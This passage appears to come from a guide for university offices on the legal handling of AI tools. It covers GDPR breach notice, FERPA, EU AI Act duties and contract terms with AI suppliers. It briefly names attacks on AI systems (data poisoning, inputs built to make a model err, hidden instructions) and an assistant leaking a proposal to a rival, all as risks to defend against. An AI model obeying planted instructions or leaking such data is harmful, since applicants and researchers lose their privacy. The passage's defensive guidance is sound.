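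In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only when the risk is high, so institutions should check which version of the law is in force.

A stolen set of embeddings should count as a possible breach of the underlying files, because thieves can partly turn embeddings back into text. The GDPR lets an institution skip telling the people affected if encryption made the stolen data unreadable, but converting text to embeddings is not encryption. The 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts only when the institution becomes aware of the breach, so it never starts if nobody notices the theft.

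Every US state also has its own breach law. Most cover specific types of information, such as Social Security numbers, so the theft of a financial-aid form would usually require a notice, but the theft of an unpublished research idea might not.

### American student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) restricts how American schools and colleges that receive federal education funding disclose student records without consent. It covers current and former students. An admissions file generally comes under FERPA once the applicant enrols, but a rejected applicant's file does not. A college that gives all applicants the same protection therefore does more than FERPA requires.

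A college may share records with an AI supplier without students' consent if the supplier does work that the college would otherwise give its own employees. The college must keep direct control over how the supplier uses and maintains the records, and the supplier may use them only for the purpose for which the college shared them. Training a general model for other customers would probably go beyond that purpose.

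FERPA also requires colleges to use reasonable methods to ensure that staff see only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. An assistant that searches every student's file for every employee would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, and object-level access checks are an obvious way to comply. FERPA does not require colleges to notify students of a breach, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that students cannot sue to enforce its limits on disclosure. The Department of Education can withhold funds, or bar an outside company from access to records for at least five years if the company misuses them.

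### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on systems it classes as *high-risk*, including AI meant to decide admission to education, filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A tool that does only a narrow preparatory task may fall outside this category, but not if it profiles people, as software that scores applicants often does. Research grants are not on the list, so the office's scoring model is probably not high-risk. A fellowship that comes with a job could be less clear, because selecting the fellow may count as recruitment.

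Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppliers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and confidentiality attacks. This is the most direct legal treatment of these attacks in this field, but it doesn't specify which defences to use or set a minimum success rate for them.

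Most of the security duties fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. A university that buys an admissions tool is usually a *deployer*, which must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the university builds its own tool or substantially modifies a bought one, it takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. An institution that deletes full prompts after a few days must make sure its remaining logs still satisfy the Act.

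These duties were due to apply to admissions and hiring systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The GDPR still applies, so an admissions office cannot wait until December 2027 to secure its applicants' data.

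### What to settle with the supplier

When a supplier handles personal data on an institution's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract. The supplier must act only on the institution's documented instructions, keep the data secure, get permission before using subcontractors, and delete or return the data at the end. These terms leave important details open for an AI service. The research office should settle at least the following:

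- **Training.** The supplier may not use proposals, questions or answers to train or improve its models. If it did so for its own purposes, it could also become legally responsible for that use.
- **Copies.** Deletion covers passages, embeddings, logs and any fine-tuned model, with a date for backups.
- **Access.** The contract limits which of the supplier's staff and subcontractors can read the text, and for what reason.
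- **Testing.** The office may test for hidden instructions and missing access checks, and see the results of the supplier's own tests.
- **Breaches.** The supplier reports a suspected breach within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. The GDPR requires it to tell the office without undue delay but gives no number of hours.

A ban on training would keep the chemist's proposal out of the supplier's next model if the supplier complied, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from sending the proposal to a rival. So the contract should also name who closes test accounts, who sets the access checks and who approves new outside connections, so that neither side leaves these jobs to the other.
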